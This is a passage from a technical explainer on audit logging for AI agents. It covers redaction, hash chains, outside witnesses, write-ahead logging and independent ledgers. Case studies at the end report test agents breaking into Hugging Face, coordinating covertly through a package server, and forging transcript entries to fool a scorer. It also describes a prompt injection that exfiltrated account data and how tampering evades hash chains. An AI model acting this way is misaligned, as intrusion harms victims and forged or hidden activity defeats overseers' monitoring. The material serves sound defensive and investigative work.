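Once the key is deleted, nobody can read the encrypted text, though it may remain in the store, in backups and at a vendor. The original log entry doesn't change, so the method works even if the encrypted payload is in a log that no one can delete. The keys take up little space. An agent that makes 100,000 calls a day, with a retention period of 30 days, needs 3 million keys at any time, one per call. At 32 bytes each, they take up 96 megabytes.

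The log should contain a hash of the encrypted payload, because a plain hash of the original text would remain after the encryption key is destroyed, and someone could still test guesses against it. Anyone with the HMAC key could also test guesses against a keyed hash of the original text, so the insurer should eventually destroy that key too. Existing keyed hashes can still be compared with each other afterwards, but no one, including the insurer, can test a new guess.

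Destroying a key doesn't erase the data if a backup of the key service still contains the key, or if an investigator has copied the decrypted text into a report. The method also can't erase only part of a record. If the insurer destroys the key for c1 at the witness's request, it loses the policyholder's part of the claim too. The insurer could encrypt each person's data under a different key, but only if its software could find everything in the text that concerns the witness.

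The insurer also has to find the right keys, and it can't search encrypted text for her name. It can look up which claims mention her in the claims system, use the claim numbers in the log to find the calls that read them, and follow the lineage from those calls to later emails.

### Defaults in current products

Many teams never choose a substitute, so the product's default settings decide for them:

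| Product | Logs without setup? | Arguments | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solace Agent Mesh, audit log | Yes | Left out | Left out, apart from error text |
| redisctl's MCP server | No | Left out unless enabled | Success, error or denial only |
| Zscaler's MCP server | No | Included, with some redacted by name | Short summary |
| OpenAI Agents SDK, tracing | Yes | Included | Included |
| Claude Code, telemetry | No | Size only | Size only |

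The entries for arguments and results describe what each product logs once logging is on. Cowork, another of Anthropic's agent products, has a similar default. Its events contain only metadata unless the customer chooses to include content.

As of April 2026, OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* says that the Agents SDK, its library for building agents, has tracing on by default in normal server-side use, and that a trace usually includes tool calls and their outputs. Developers read the traces on OpenAI's website. If the insurer built its agent with the SDK and left tracing on, the text of claim 4471 would probably go into a trace. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) points out that an encrypted connection protects content from eavesdroppers but not from the vendor at the other end, so encryption wouldn't keep the text from OpenAI. An insurer that uses OpenAI's models sends OpenAI the text anyway,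 but the trace is another copy, which anyone with access to the traces can read.

A setting in the SDK is supposed to keep the trace but leave out the inputs and outputs of tool calls. In August 2025, the user panilya reported that it did not cover agents that another agent calls as tools (*trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*). In the forum post *Sensitive data in logs*, another user reported that turning off tracing had worked, but that sensitive content still appeared in the separate logs on OpenAI's website. These are individual reports, and OpenAI may have fixed both problems since. The insurer can easily test its own setup by putting an invented name into a test claim and searching every log for it.

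Defaults also change. Before version 3.0 of its library, Sentry treated tool inputs and outputs as personal data and left them out unless the developer enabled them, according to Sentry's *OpenAI Agents*. The current version of Sentry's *Data Privacy* says the library collects them by default. A team that relied on the old default could start sending claim texts to Sentry by upgrading, so it is better to set the option explicitly.

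### Recording why a value is missing

When redisctl's log has no arguments for a call, the tool may have taken none, or the administrator may not have turned on argument logging. A reader needs to know the settings on that day to tell which. Even when an administrator has turned on tool output logging, Claude Code records no output if the call ends in an error, the agent reads an image, or a web search has moved to the background.

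The text "[REDACTED]" is a better signal than an empty space, but it is not reliable either, because a model that has read a redacted document might write "[REDACTED]" in an email itself. The reason for a missing value therefore needs its own field. For c3, the decision record could include this (with shortened fingerprints):

```json
{
  "payload": {
    "to": {
      "state": "withheld",
      "rule": "log-03",
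      "hmac": "5ad0e17c",
      "hmac_key": "2026-09"
    },
    "body": {
      "state": "stored",
      "pointer": "p-9041",
      "size": "1-2 KB",
      "hmac": "c81f4b26",
      "hmac_key": "2026-09"
    },
    "result": {
      "state": "never_captured",
      "cause": "timeout"
    }
  }
}
```

"Withheld" means that the harness had the address but left it out under rule log-03 of the logging policy. An investigator who sees "withheld" can ask for the rule and look for the address in the mail service's log. "Never captured" means that the logging code had nothing to store, so there is no point in asking the insurer's log administrators for the value. If the harness had received a result but a fault had prevented it from storing the text, the state should still be "never captured", with "logging error" as the cause.

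### Choices for the insurer's agent

| Value | Stored as | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Claim number in c1 | Raw | Which claim the agent opened |
| Text of claim 4471 | The file's version number in the claims system, a health label and the sanitisation report | What the claim contained, if the claims system still has that version |
| Recipient's address | Keyed hash, and whether the address is outside the company and matches the customer's file | Whether c2, c3 and c4 had the same recipient |
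| Body of each email, including the denied one | Pointer to the payload store for 90 days, keyed hash and size range | The full text for 90 days, then only whether two texts were equal |
| Access key for the mail service | The key's name, never its value | Which key to replace after a leak |
| The mail service's confirmation | Raw, if its format is fixed | Which entry in the mail service's log belongs to c4 |
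| Error messages | Code in the log, full text in the payload store | What kind of failure occurred |

The payload store has to keep the body of c2 because, unlike the text of the claim, it exists in no other system. The 90 days are only an example.

### Fuller capture for risky or denied calls only

Recording everything about a few calls and little about the rest would reduce the amount of sensitive data. redisctl offers four levels of logging, which work by dropping whole entries. If the insurer used the same levels, counted the timeout as an error and didn't class sending email as destructive, it would get these entries:

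| Level | c1 | c2 | c3 | c4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All calls | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writes, errors and denials | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Destructive calls, errors and denials | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Errors and denials | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Redis suggests the last level for monitoring production systems, where it limits noise. At the insurer, that level would omit the reading of the claim and the second email. Only the first level includes c1, the likely source of the data in the complaint. It would be safer to keep a decision record for every call and use the risk level only to decide which payloads to store.

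Even then, the selection depends on a judgement made before anyone knows what went wrong. If a policy check wrongly classifies a call as harmless, the harness also discards the evidence of that mistake. Each call in the STAC attacks looks harmless on its own, so a rule that checks calls one by one might store none of them. An investigator would also have no ordinary payloads to compare with a suspicious one. Denied calls often contain the data that the check was meant to keep inside, so storing them in full requires the strictest protection.

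The insurer could reduce these gaps by keeping all payloads for a day or two and then deleting most of them. When a call is denied, held or fails, the harness would mark that call and every earlier call in its lineage for longer storage. The hold on c3 would therefore also preserve the payload of c1.

A small random sample can catch some of the problems that no rule flags. If the insurer keeps 1% of sessions in full and a fault affects 300 sessions, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The sample has to consist of whole sessions, because a harness that chose 1% of calls independently would keep both c1 and c3 in only one of every 10,000 such sessions on average.

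## Keeping the record complete and unaltered

Whatever the insurer logs, an investigator has to know whether the log has integrity and is complete. A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, and it is complete if no entry is missing. If someone removed the record of c4, every remaining entry could be genuine, but the log would show only one of the two emails the agent sent.

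Most products that promise "tamper-proof" logs protect integrity. Completeness is harder, and it takes more than cryptography.

### The writer and the store

The harness runs the tool calls, so it can log each one regardless of what the model generates. If the model instead had to record its own actions with a logging tool, it might skip an entry, describe a call that never happened, or follow a planted instruction to log nothing. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools issues a signed receipt for each call and then compares the model's claims with the receipts. The model has invented a call if it refers to a receipt that doesn't exist, and has left one out if its answer never mentions an existing receipt.

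The agent must also be unable to change the log. A coding agent with a command line can edit any file its user account can write to, so a different account should own the log and allow the harness only to add entries.

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating groups of agents, uses separate recorders for model calls, tool calls, messages between agents, memory writes and delegations. The recorders are not agents, so an instruction hidden in the text they record can't steer them. Each one numbers its entries in order, so a jump from 45 to 47 shows that an entry is missing.

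Entries can also be lost by accident when several processes write to one log at the same time. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports that 9.66% of records disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight, and that nothing signalled the loss. It is safer to have a single process write all the entries.

### A hash chain over three entries

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. *halo-record*, a small open-source package for recording agents' actions, builds one like this:

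1. It takes the new record and adds the previous record's hash. The first record has no predecessor, so it gets 64 zeros.
2. It converts the result to canonical JSON.
3. It hashes this text with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and stores the hash in the record.

Suppose the insurer's log starts with c2. With invented hashes of four characters, the chain might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
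|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c2, denied | 0000 | 7a1e |
| 2 | c3, sent, outcome unknown | 7a1e | d40b |
| 3 | c4, sent, succeeded | d40b | 92c6 |

To verify the chain, a program recomputes every entry's own hash and checks that each "previous hash" matches the entry before. Now suppose a developer wants the second email to look justified and changes the outcome of c3 from "unknown" to "failed":

- If the developer changes nothing else, the program computes 3f58 for entry 2 but finds d40b stored there. The hash check fails at entry 2.
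- If the developer also replaces the stored hash with 3f58, entry 2 passes. But entry 3 still has d40b as its previous hash, so the link check fails at entry 3.
- If the developer then corrects the link in entry 3 and recomputes that entry's own hash, which becomes e07d, every check passes.

Anyone can verify the hash chain, because verification needs no secret key. But anyone who can write to the file, including its operator, can also edit an entry and recompute the hashes from that point on. A chain held by its operator therefore doesn't prove that nobody edited it, although the package's documentation says it does.

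Deleting the last entry is even easier. If the developer removes entry 3, the other two still have correct hashes and a correct link. Nothing in entry 2 refers to entry 3, so the shortened chain still passes verification.

### A witness outside the operator's control

The remedy in halo-record is a witness, an outside party that periodically receives the number of records and the latest hash. The witness never receives the records themselves, so this method suits a log that should spread as little data as possible.

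Suppose the witness stored "3, 92c6" at three o'clock. If the developer later deletes c4, the log has two entries instead of three. If the developer rewrites c3 and recomputes the later hashes, the count is right but the third hash is e07d instead of 92c6. The check still works after the log grows, because the program can compare the witness's value with the hash of the third entry.

This protects only entries that existed when the witness received its values. With hourly updates, the developer could delete c4 unnoticed between 14:12 and 15:00. The witness also has to be independent of whoever might cheat. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* says that a witness run by an operator proves nothing to that operator's customers. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, hopes to fund it by running a witness service. He says most adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

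A witness can't reveal that the harness failed to write an entry, although the documentation also presents it as proof of completeness. Zhao proves this by comparing two possible histories, the same test that shows when a rule is undecidable. If the harness left out a forbidden email, the entries, the signatures and the witness's values would be the same as if the agent had never sent it.

### Four levels of integrity

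*Auditable Agents* grades the protection of a log on a four-level scale:

| Level | Name | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries unnoticed |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography protects each one |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing an entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | Outsiders can verify entries without relying on the original system |

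A higher level isn't always safer. A level 2 log in an ordinary file can lose its last entry unnoticed, while a level 1 log in a store that actually prevents deletions can't. An insurer would want a level 2 log kept in such a store. A level 3 signature shows which key signed an entry, but if the harness holds that key, whoever controls the harness can sign false entries. The scale has no separate level for an outside witness.

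Signing a log after an incident helps only from then on. It can't show that nobody altered the log earlier.

### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine a hash chain with two further layers and measure what each one adds. Every event in their log has eight fields:

1. **Intent:** the tool and arguments the model proposed, without its reasoning.
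2. **Policy evaluation:** the rules applied, their verdicts and the policy version.
3. **Human approval:** who approved the action, when, and what the screen showed.
4. **Execution:** the command or request that actually ran.
5. **Effects:** the result, change or error.
6. **Context provenance:** the sources and earlier results behind the action.
7. **Code provenance:** hashes of the agent's and the tools' code.
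8. **Delegation provenance:** which agent asked for the action, and with what authority.

The intent, execution and effects fields contain payload, so the recorder can encrypt the full event and store it outside the chain. The chain then covers only a short record with a hash of the event and a few details such as the tool's name and the time. Each event has its own encryption key, so the insurer can disclose three events out of a thousand. However, destroying one event's key doesn't erase that event while the key for the whole batch exists, because the recorder derives the event keys from the batch key and could derive that one again.

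The layer above the chain is a Merkle tree, which condenses a batch of entries into a single hash. For the insurer's four calls, with h₁ to h₄ as the hashes of their records, the tree looks like this:

h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

A change to any record changes the root. To prove that the record of c4 was in the batch, the insurer gives the recipient that record, h₃ and h₁₂. The recipient computes h₄, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the published root without seeing the other three records. The recorder uses batches of 100, so a proof needs seven hashes, or 224 bytes.

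The top layer combines each batch's root with the previous batch's value and publishes the result on a blockchain, which serves as the witness. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly.

Bindschaedler and colleagues attacked an artificial log of 10,000 events at ten different positions. These are the shares of attacks that each set of layers detected:

| Attack | Chain only | Chain and Merkle trees | All layers |
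|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Showing different readers different histories | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed edits and deletions only at the last event, which had no successor to expose the change. (An event in this chain doesn't store its own hash, as a halo-record entry does.)

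The 90% figure would fall to 0% against an attacker who recomputed the later hashes. The Merkle trees caught changes to the last event because 10,000 is a multiple of 100, so that event was already in a finished batch. In an ordinary log, up to 99 recent events have no Merkle root yet. If the attacker fully controls the machine, nobody can trust anything it writes afterwards, however well the layers work.

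### What the protection costs

The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for plain JSON logging. Every hundredth event took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder had to close a batch and sign its root. It used 512 bytes per event, not counting encrypted payloads in a separate store. The insurer's decision record for c3 is roughly twice that size, about a kilobyte without spaces and line breaks. The storage needed is then:

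| | 1,000 calls | 1 million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Flight Recorder, one event per call | 0.5 MB | 512 MB |
| Flight Recorder, two events per call | 1 MB | 1 GB |
| Insurer's decision records, at 1 KB each | 1 MB | 1 GB |

If each call produces one event, recording a million calls would take about 48 seconds at the median rate, and closing 10,000 batches would add about five minutes. Neither time nor storage is a good reason to leave out integrity protection.

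Under the researchers' fee assumptions, publishing the roots for a million events would cost about $23 on a cheaper network built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, or nearly $69,000 on Ethereum itself. Most insurers won't need either. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a public blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. Otherwise, an ordinary witness or timestamping service is simpler.

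### Writing before acting

A harness that writes its log entry only after a call ends can fail to record the call. If it crashes after sending c3 but before writing the entry, the email goes out but the log has no entry for it. Databases have long avoided this by recording each change before making it, a method called write-ahead logging. *LogAct* (2026) applies the idea to agents, although an agent's actions don't follow a fixed format and often have no predefined undo procedure.

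For the insurer, this means splitting the decision record in two. The harness writes an intent entry with the request, decision and approval before it sends the call, and an outcome entry afterwards:

```json
{ "entry": 5, "call": "c3", "phase": "intent",
  "approval": "a-55", "time": "2026-09-14T14:11:52.650Z" }
{ "entry": 6, "call": "c3", "phase": "outcome",
  "status": "unknown", "time": "2026-09-14T14:12:22.655Z" }
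```

An intent without an outcome is a visible gap:

| Moment of the crash | Log with outcomes only | Log with intent and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent entry | Nothing | Nothing, and the harness sent nothing |
| After the intent entry, before sending | Nothing | Intent only |
| After sending, before the outcome entry | Nothing | Intent only |
| After the outcome entry | Outcome | Both |

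The two middle rows look the same in the new log, so the investigator still has to check with the mail service whether the email went out. *L3M* (2026) is a harness that stores its records before anything they authorise can leave the program. It has the same limit because an action and the record of its result are separate operations, and a crash can happen between them.

After a restart, the harness should mark in the log any tool call that was interrupted and has no recorded result. The harness in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) either gives each such call the placeholder result "outcome unknown, check before repeating" or does not continue until a person has resolved the problem. Its developers tested this by killing the program before, during and after a tool call. They counted an entry as written once the operating system had accepted it, even if it was not yet on the disk, so a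 power cut could still erase the latest entries.

Not all designs yet record an action before taking it. According to the review of related designs in *Janus* (2026), a published specification for agent receipts has the system write them only after execution.

### When the log is unavailable

If the log's disk is full or its server is down, the harness can either stop the agent's calls or let them run unrecorded. Under strict write-ahead logging, the harness must stop them, because it can't send a call until the call's intent entry is in the log.

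If an agent keeps making calls when its log fails, an attacker can fill the disk and then use the agent unobserved. Even a harmless fault leaves a period for which nobody can confirm that the agent kept the rules. But if the agent stops, every log failure interrupts customer service, and the same attacker can shut down the agent by filling the disk. For an agent that sends urgent medical alerts, failing to send a message could do more harm than failing to record it.

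While the log is down, the insurer can treat some calls differently from others. The harness should hold emails to outside addresses, because they can wait an hour and no other system records their approvals. The agent could keep reading claims for a short time, because the claims system logs each read, while the harness keeps its own entries in a local buffer. When the log is working again, the harness should add the buffered entries and a note of when the failure began and ended.

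An unavailable witness is less serious than an unavailable log. Agent Flight Recorder lets actions proceed when it can't reach the blockchain. It still writes the entries, but an attacker has more time to alter them before it publishes the next root.

### Comparison with an independent source

A hash chain can reveal changes made to a log after the harness writes it, but it can't reveal that the log was false when written. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Hearsay* by adding a hash chain to the coding agent aider. The chain verified in all 14 runs where they made aider omit the model's reply from its log, and in all 14 where they made it add a sentence the model had never produced.

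They then compared the harness's log with a ledger kept outside the harness. One part of the ledger recorded all traffic with the model, and the other recorded which processes started and which files changed. Ledger entries missing from the log counted as omissions, and log entries with no match in the ledger counted as inventions or alterations. This comparison exposed all 28 false logs. In a stricter test, with a different model and all rules fixed beforehand, it found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered logs.

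Reading logs carefully was not a reliable way to detect alterations. In an earlier test, the model with the best balance of hits and false alarms flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Human readers, judged by majority verdict, flagged 37% and 10%.

The comparison also found a fault nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When the model sent several, or a call with an invalid argument, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This affected 19 of 28 runs with one model, yet the logs looked orderly. Dai and colleagues also had a language model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework.

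A harness can also falsify part of the ledger. In one experiment, the harness changed a software test from failed to passed before the result reached the model or the log, so the record of model traffic contained the false result. The process record exposed the change because it contained the test program's error code.

Such a ledger contains the complete traffic with the model, including the text of claim 4471, so keeping one would undo much of the benefit the insurer gets from metadata-only logging. The model's provider may already hold a copy. In the stricter test, Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls, and each matched the ledger exactly. If the provider keeps its copies long enough, the insurer could request them for a disputed session instead of storing its own.

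The mail service's log is a less intrusive source. The insurer can compare it with its own log using little more than times and message counts:

| Harness's log | Mail service's log | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| c3, outcome unknown | Accepted at 14:11:53 | c3 succeeded |
| c4, succeeded | Accepted at 14:12:26 | The entries agree |
| Nothing | Accepted at 15:40 | A missing entry, or mail sent by another route |
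| A call that succeeded | Nothing | A false entry, or a gap in the mail service's log |

Zhao describes an invented case like the one in the third row, in which a mail gateway shows four emails but the agent's signed and chained log has only three. The agent may have sent the fourth by an unrecorded route, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own mail account would rule out the last explanation, if nobody else has the password.

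*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service an agent calls issue a receipt for each action. But if there are no receipts, the agent may have done nothing, or it may have used services that don't issue them.

### Actions that never passed the tool boundary

The called service's log helps only if the insurer knows which service to ask, and a script can contact any server without another tool call. Operating-system tracing can reveal such traffic. In one of Zheng and colleagues' tests of AgentSight, a coding agent was building a program. The program's instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden command that looked like a necessary build step. The agent followed the command, reading the machine's list of user accounts and sending it to an outside server. AgentSight captured the sequence from the page visit to the transfer and condensed 521 system events into 37.

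The insurer could make a much simpler comparison. Its agent has two tools, so the agent's process should connect only to the model's provider, the claims system, the mail service and the log. Any other connection needs an explanation, and so does a connection to the mail service that has no matching intent entry. This check requires only the addresses and times of connections. It would miss a script that sends data through a permitted service, and any activity on other machines.

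### Recovering information when the log is missing

Sometimes the log is lost, or someone copies an agent's text into a report without recording where it came from. *Auditable Agents* reports experiments on how much an auditor can still recover in such cases. The experiments use a method that Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) developed in *When Only the Final Text Survives* for groups of agents that write a text together.

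Each agent has a secret key that slightly changes the probabilities of its next token as it writes. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the finished text, calculates which key fits best at each point, and marks a boundary wherever the best-fitting key changes.

With four to six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, the method assigned 81.8 to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. The recovered passages overlapped with the true ones by 0.814 to 0.843, where 1 is perfect, and the recovered order of the agents' passages had a similarity of 0.912 to 0.949 to the true order. In a harder test, on transcripts stripped of all agent names, agent-level attribution reached only 21.5 to 24.5%, compared with 0 to 4.2% for other methods.

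The method works only if every agent uses its key while it writes and the auditor has a register of the keys. The experiments did not include an attacker who tries to remove the signal. Even when it works, the method identifies only who wrote which passage, not which tools an agent called or who approved the calls. The insurer has only one agent, so it would learn almost nothing about the double mail from this method.

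## How investigators have used agent records

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two weeks later, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Both incidents left far more records than the insurer's double mail, and the published accounts show roughly what investigators could learn from them.

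### Hugging Face's side of the intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own security data. The company uses a language model to separate real warnings from noise, and several related warnings revealed the break-in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut off their access on Monday 13 July. It has since improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

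The disclosure, published on 16 July, mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later timeline by the company, which gives about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 groups. The blogger Dubach added up the timeline's daily totals and got 17,613. The actions run from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July.

That period begins two days before the agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. The company could look back that far because its main source was the agents' own logs on an outside sandbox, a separate machine where they had run commands. It matched these with logs from its own servers. The total counts only the actions Hugging Face could recover, so it is a minimum.

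The agents had encrypted many of their payloads, and Hugging Face used a language model to decipher most of them. The company had first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It therefore ran an open model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimated that the analysis took hours instead of days.

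On 16 July, the company had thousands of the intruder's commands, but it didn't know which model had carried out the attack and had not yet identified who was running the agents.

### How the two companies found the connection

OpenAI had the rest of the evidence. According to its technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July about unusual calls by accounts linked to Artifactory, a server from which the agents could install software packages. Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later, but they did not yet know of any link to Hugging Face.

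The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. When they sent the credentials to Hugging Face, it replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account at the third company.

The two companies made the connection by matching a few identifiers, apparently without needing the agents' reasoning. Hashes of the credentials, either plain or made with a shared key, would probably have been enough.

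### Warnings that OpenAI already had

The link emerged nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, but OpenAI had earlier warnings:

| Date | What staff saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with others through the package server, and forbidden internet access | None mentioned |
| 27 June | A scan of the internal network, which responders traced to a security test whose agents were using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
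| 5 July | An outage of the server, and signs that someone had taken control of it | OpenAI took the server offline, kept its storage and built a new one |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link a day later |

The tests resumed on 7 July, and a new message board appeared on the rebuilt server the next day.

Responders already knew on 27 June that agents were using the server to communicate, so missing records do not explain this delay. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know the board existed or recognize the significance of the messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

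Other evidence was in text that nobody had checked for it. After the incident, OpenAI ran new searches on millions of past runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply in one training run behind the main model.

OpenAI also says that its current monitor, which reads the models' reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The claim may be true, but outsiders can't easily check it, and the company expanded this monitoring after learning what the incident looked like.

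### What outside investigators received

OpenAI gave three outside researchers access to its records. Two came from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

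The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained one agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model generates before it acts. From these records, they concluded that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

The board's raw data had about 1.2 million entries, 17 times the number of messages and files. Agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces, and these pieces made up about 87% of the entries. Counting log entries would have greatly overstated how much the agents communicated.

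The researchers also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right transcripts. The first 285 or so came from a search for signs of the intrusion. To test them, the researchers drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for each message's author in the transcripts. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they found the author for only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

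OpenAI then searched for every transcript that mentioned the board and supplied 1,196. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and found a likely author for six of the other seven. They estimate that the transcripts they had covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The insurer could use the same test. If it draws 100 emails at random from the mail service's log and finds only 60 of them in the harness's log, the harness's log is badly incomplete.

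OpenAI kept considerable control over the investigation. It set the dates, agreed on a list of seven questions, and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their private report had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed them to publish 30. They took no payment except free use of OpenAI's models. They write that OpenAI was forthcoming and that they stand by their conclusions.

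A commenter on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have access and editorial independence similar to those of the US National Transportation Safety Board. The objection has some merit, since readers can't check the findings against the transcripts.

### Reading more than people can read

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the average was 5 million, the whole set had 6.5 billion tokens. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 160 working years to read it once. A model could process it in about 16 minutes at the highest rate that OpenAI allowed the researchers.

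They therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used about $400,000 worth of computing. The work went roughly like this:

1. The model went through every transcript looking for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people. It listed the relevant entries and rated each from 1 to 5.
2. Other agents read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports.
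3. The researchers read selected excerpts and checked what they could.

They repeated this for 12 kinds of behaviour. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers had no time to read much of the output from some searches.

The analysis contained errors that the researchers did not notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third summarised a case in which an attacking agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, but the summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

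There was also a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the attacking agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that was now reading the evidence. The researchers did not catch it lying, but they doubt they would have noticed. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, though it chose that model for other reasons.

The searches found mainly what the researchers had asked for. An early search for deception missed agents that had falsified their tool calls. The researchers later discovered this behavior and were able to run a new search for it because OpenAI had kept the full text, not just computed attributes.

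### Missing times and false entries

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from points where an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and spaced the other actions evenly in between.

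The researchers tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, and 99.8% were within five minutes. Where known times were rare, the errors could be much larger, and the worst was about nine hours. As a result, the researchers can't be certain which agent first used some of the techniques.

In this case, investigators used the payload in place of the missing metadata, but this took a good deal of work. A timestamp like those in the insurer's decision record takes 24 characters.

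When a sandbox reset, the agent's recent history disappeared from its transcript. The researchers estimate that these resets erased 3 to 4% of the activity. Other transcripts ended too early.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained false entries, in which the recorded command or output differed from what had happened. One transcript shows a command that should print "REAL", followed by the output "SPOOFTEST". The false entries the researchers found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they might have missed more careful forgeries. The agents' stated aim was to fool the program that scored their test, not later investigators.

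OpenAI's own report, by contrast, says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records affected the logs that OpenAI's graders and monitors read. Both accounts could be correct if the graders and monitors read logs other than the transcripts, but neither report explains the difference.

Changing old entries seems to have been harder. Agents could edit some log files inside their own sandboxes, but the transcripts came from a separate mechanism, and the researchers found no case of an agent successfully changing an existing entry. They are slightly less sure about the message board, because OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over its server. They think it unlikely that agents had altered the board but can't rule it out. Hashes stored earlier with an outside witness could have shown whether older messages had been changed.

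### The AI Security Institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI had deliberately given its agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. An outside connection from one of these agents was therefore not suspicious in itself, whereas one from the insurer's agent would be.

On 28 July, the Institute noticed "unusual data transfers" leaving its systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The investigation that followed found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The attempts failed and the Institute knows of no real harm, according to the technical report quoted in Willison (2026).

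The Institute began to investigate within an hour of the discovery, according to Cyber Daily, and Out-Law reports that it moved quickly to declare an incident and end the tests. Containment may have taken longer than an hour. The activity had begun on 25 July, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed the transfers.

The Institute published its findings on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It had far less to read than the investigators at OpenAI, who had over a thousand long transcripts and a message board.

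### Which findings needed the text

None of these investigators tried to work from metadata alone, so the last column of this table is an inference:

| Finding | Evidence | Would metadata have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Something was wrong at OpenAI and AISI | Network scans, an outage, account activity and data transfers | Yes |
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | Matching credentials, a server name and an account | Yes, if the logs kept these identifiers or comparable hashes |
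| About 1,200 agents used the board | The board's name in the transcripts | Yes, if the server had recorded which agent made each request |
| When the agents acted | Clock times in tool results | Yes, with a timestamp for each action |
| Some transcript entries were false | Outputs that did not fit their commands | No, unless an independent record showed what ran |
| AISI's agents took 19 unsanctioned actions | Probably commands and their targets | Only in part, since a destination does not show what the agent tried to do there |
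| Why the agents attacked Hugging Face | Messages and reasoning | No |

The messages and reasoning suggested that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. Hugging Face's logs alone, which showed an intruder collecting credentials and private data, would have fit an ordinary theft. OpenAI also found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. This helped identify impossible tasks as one cause of the behaviour, which a count of network requests would not have revealed.

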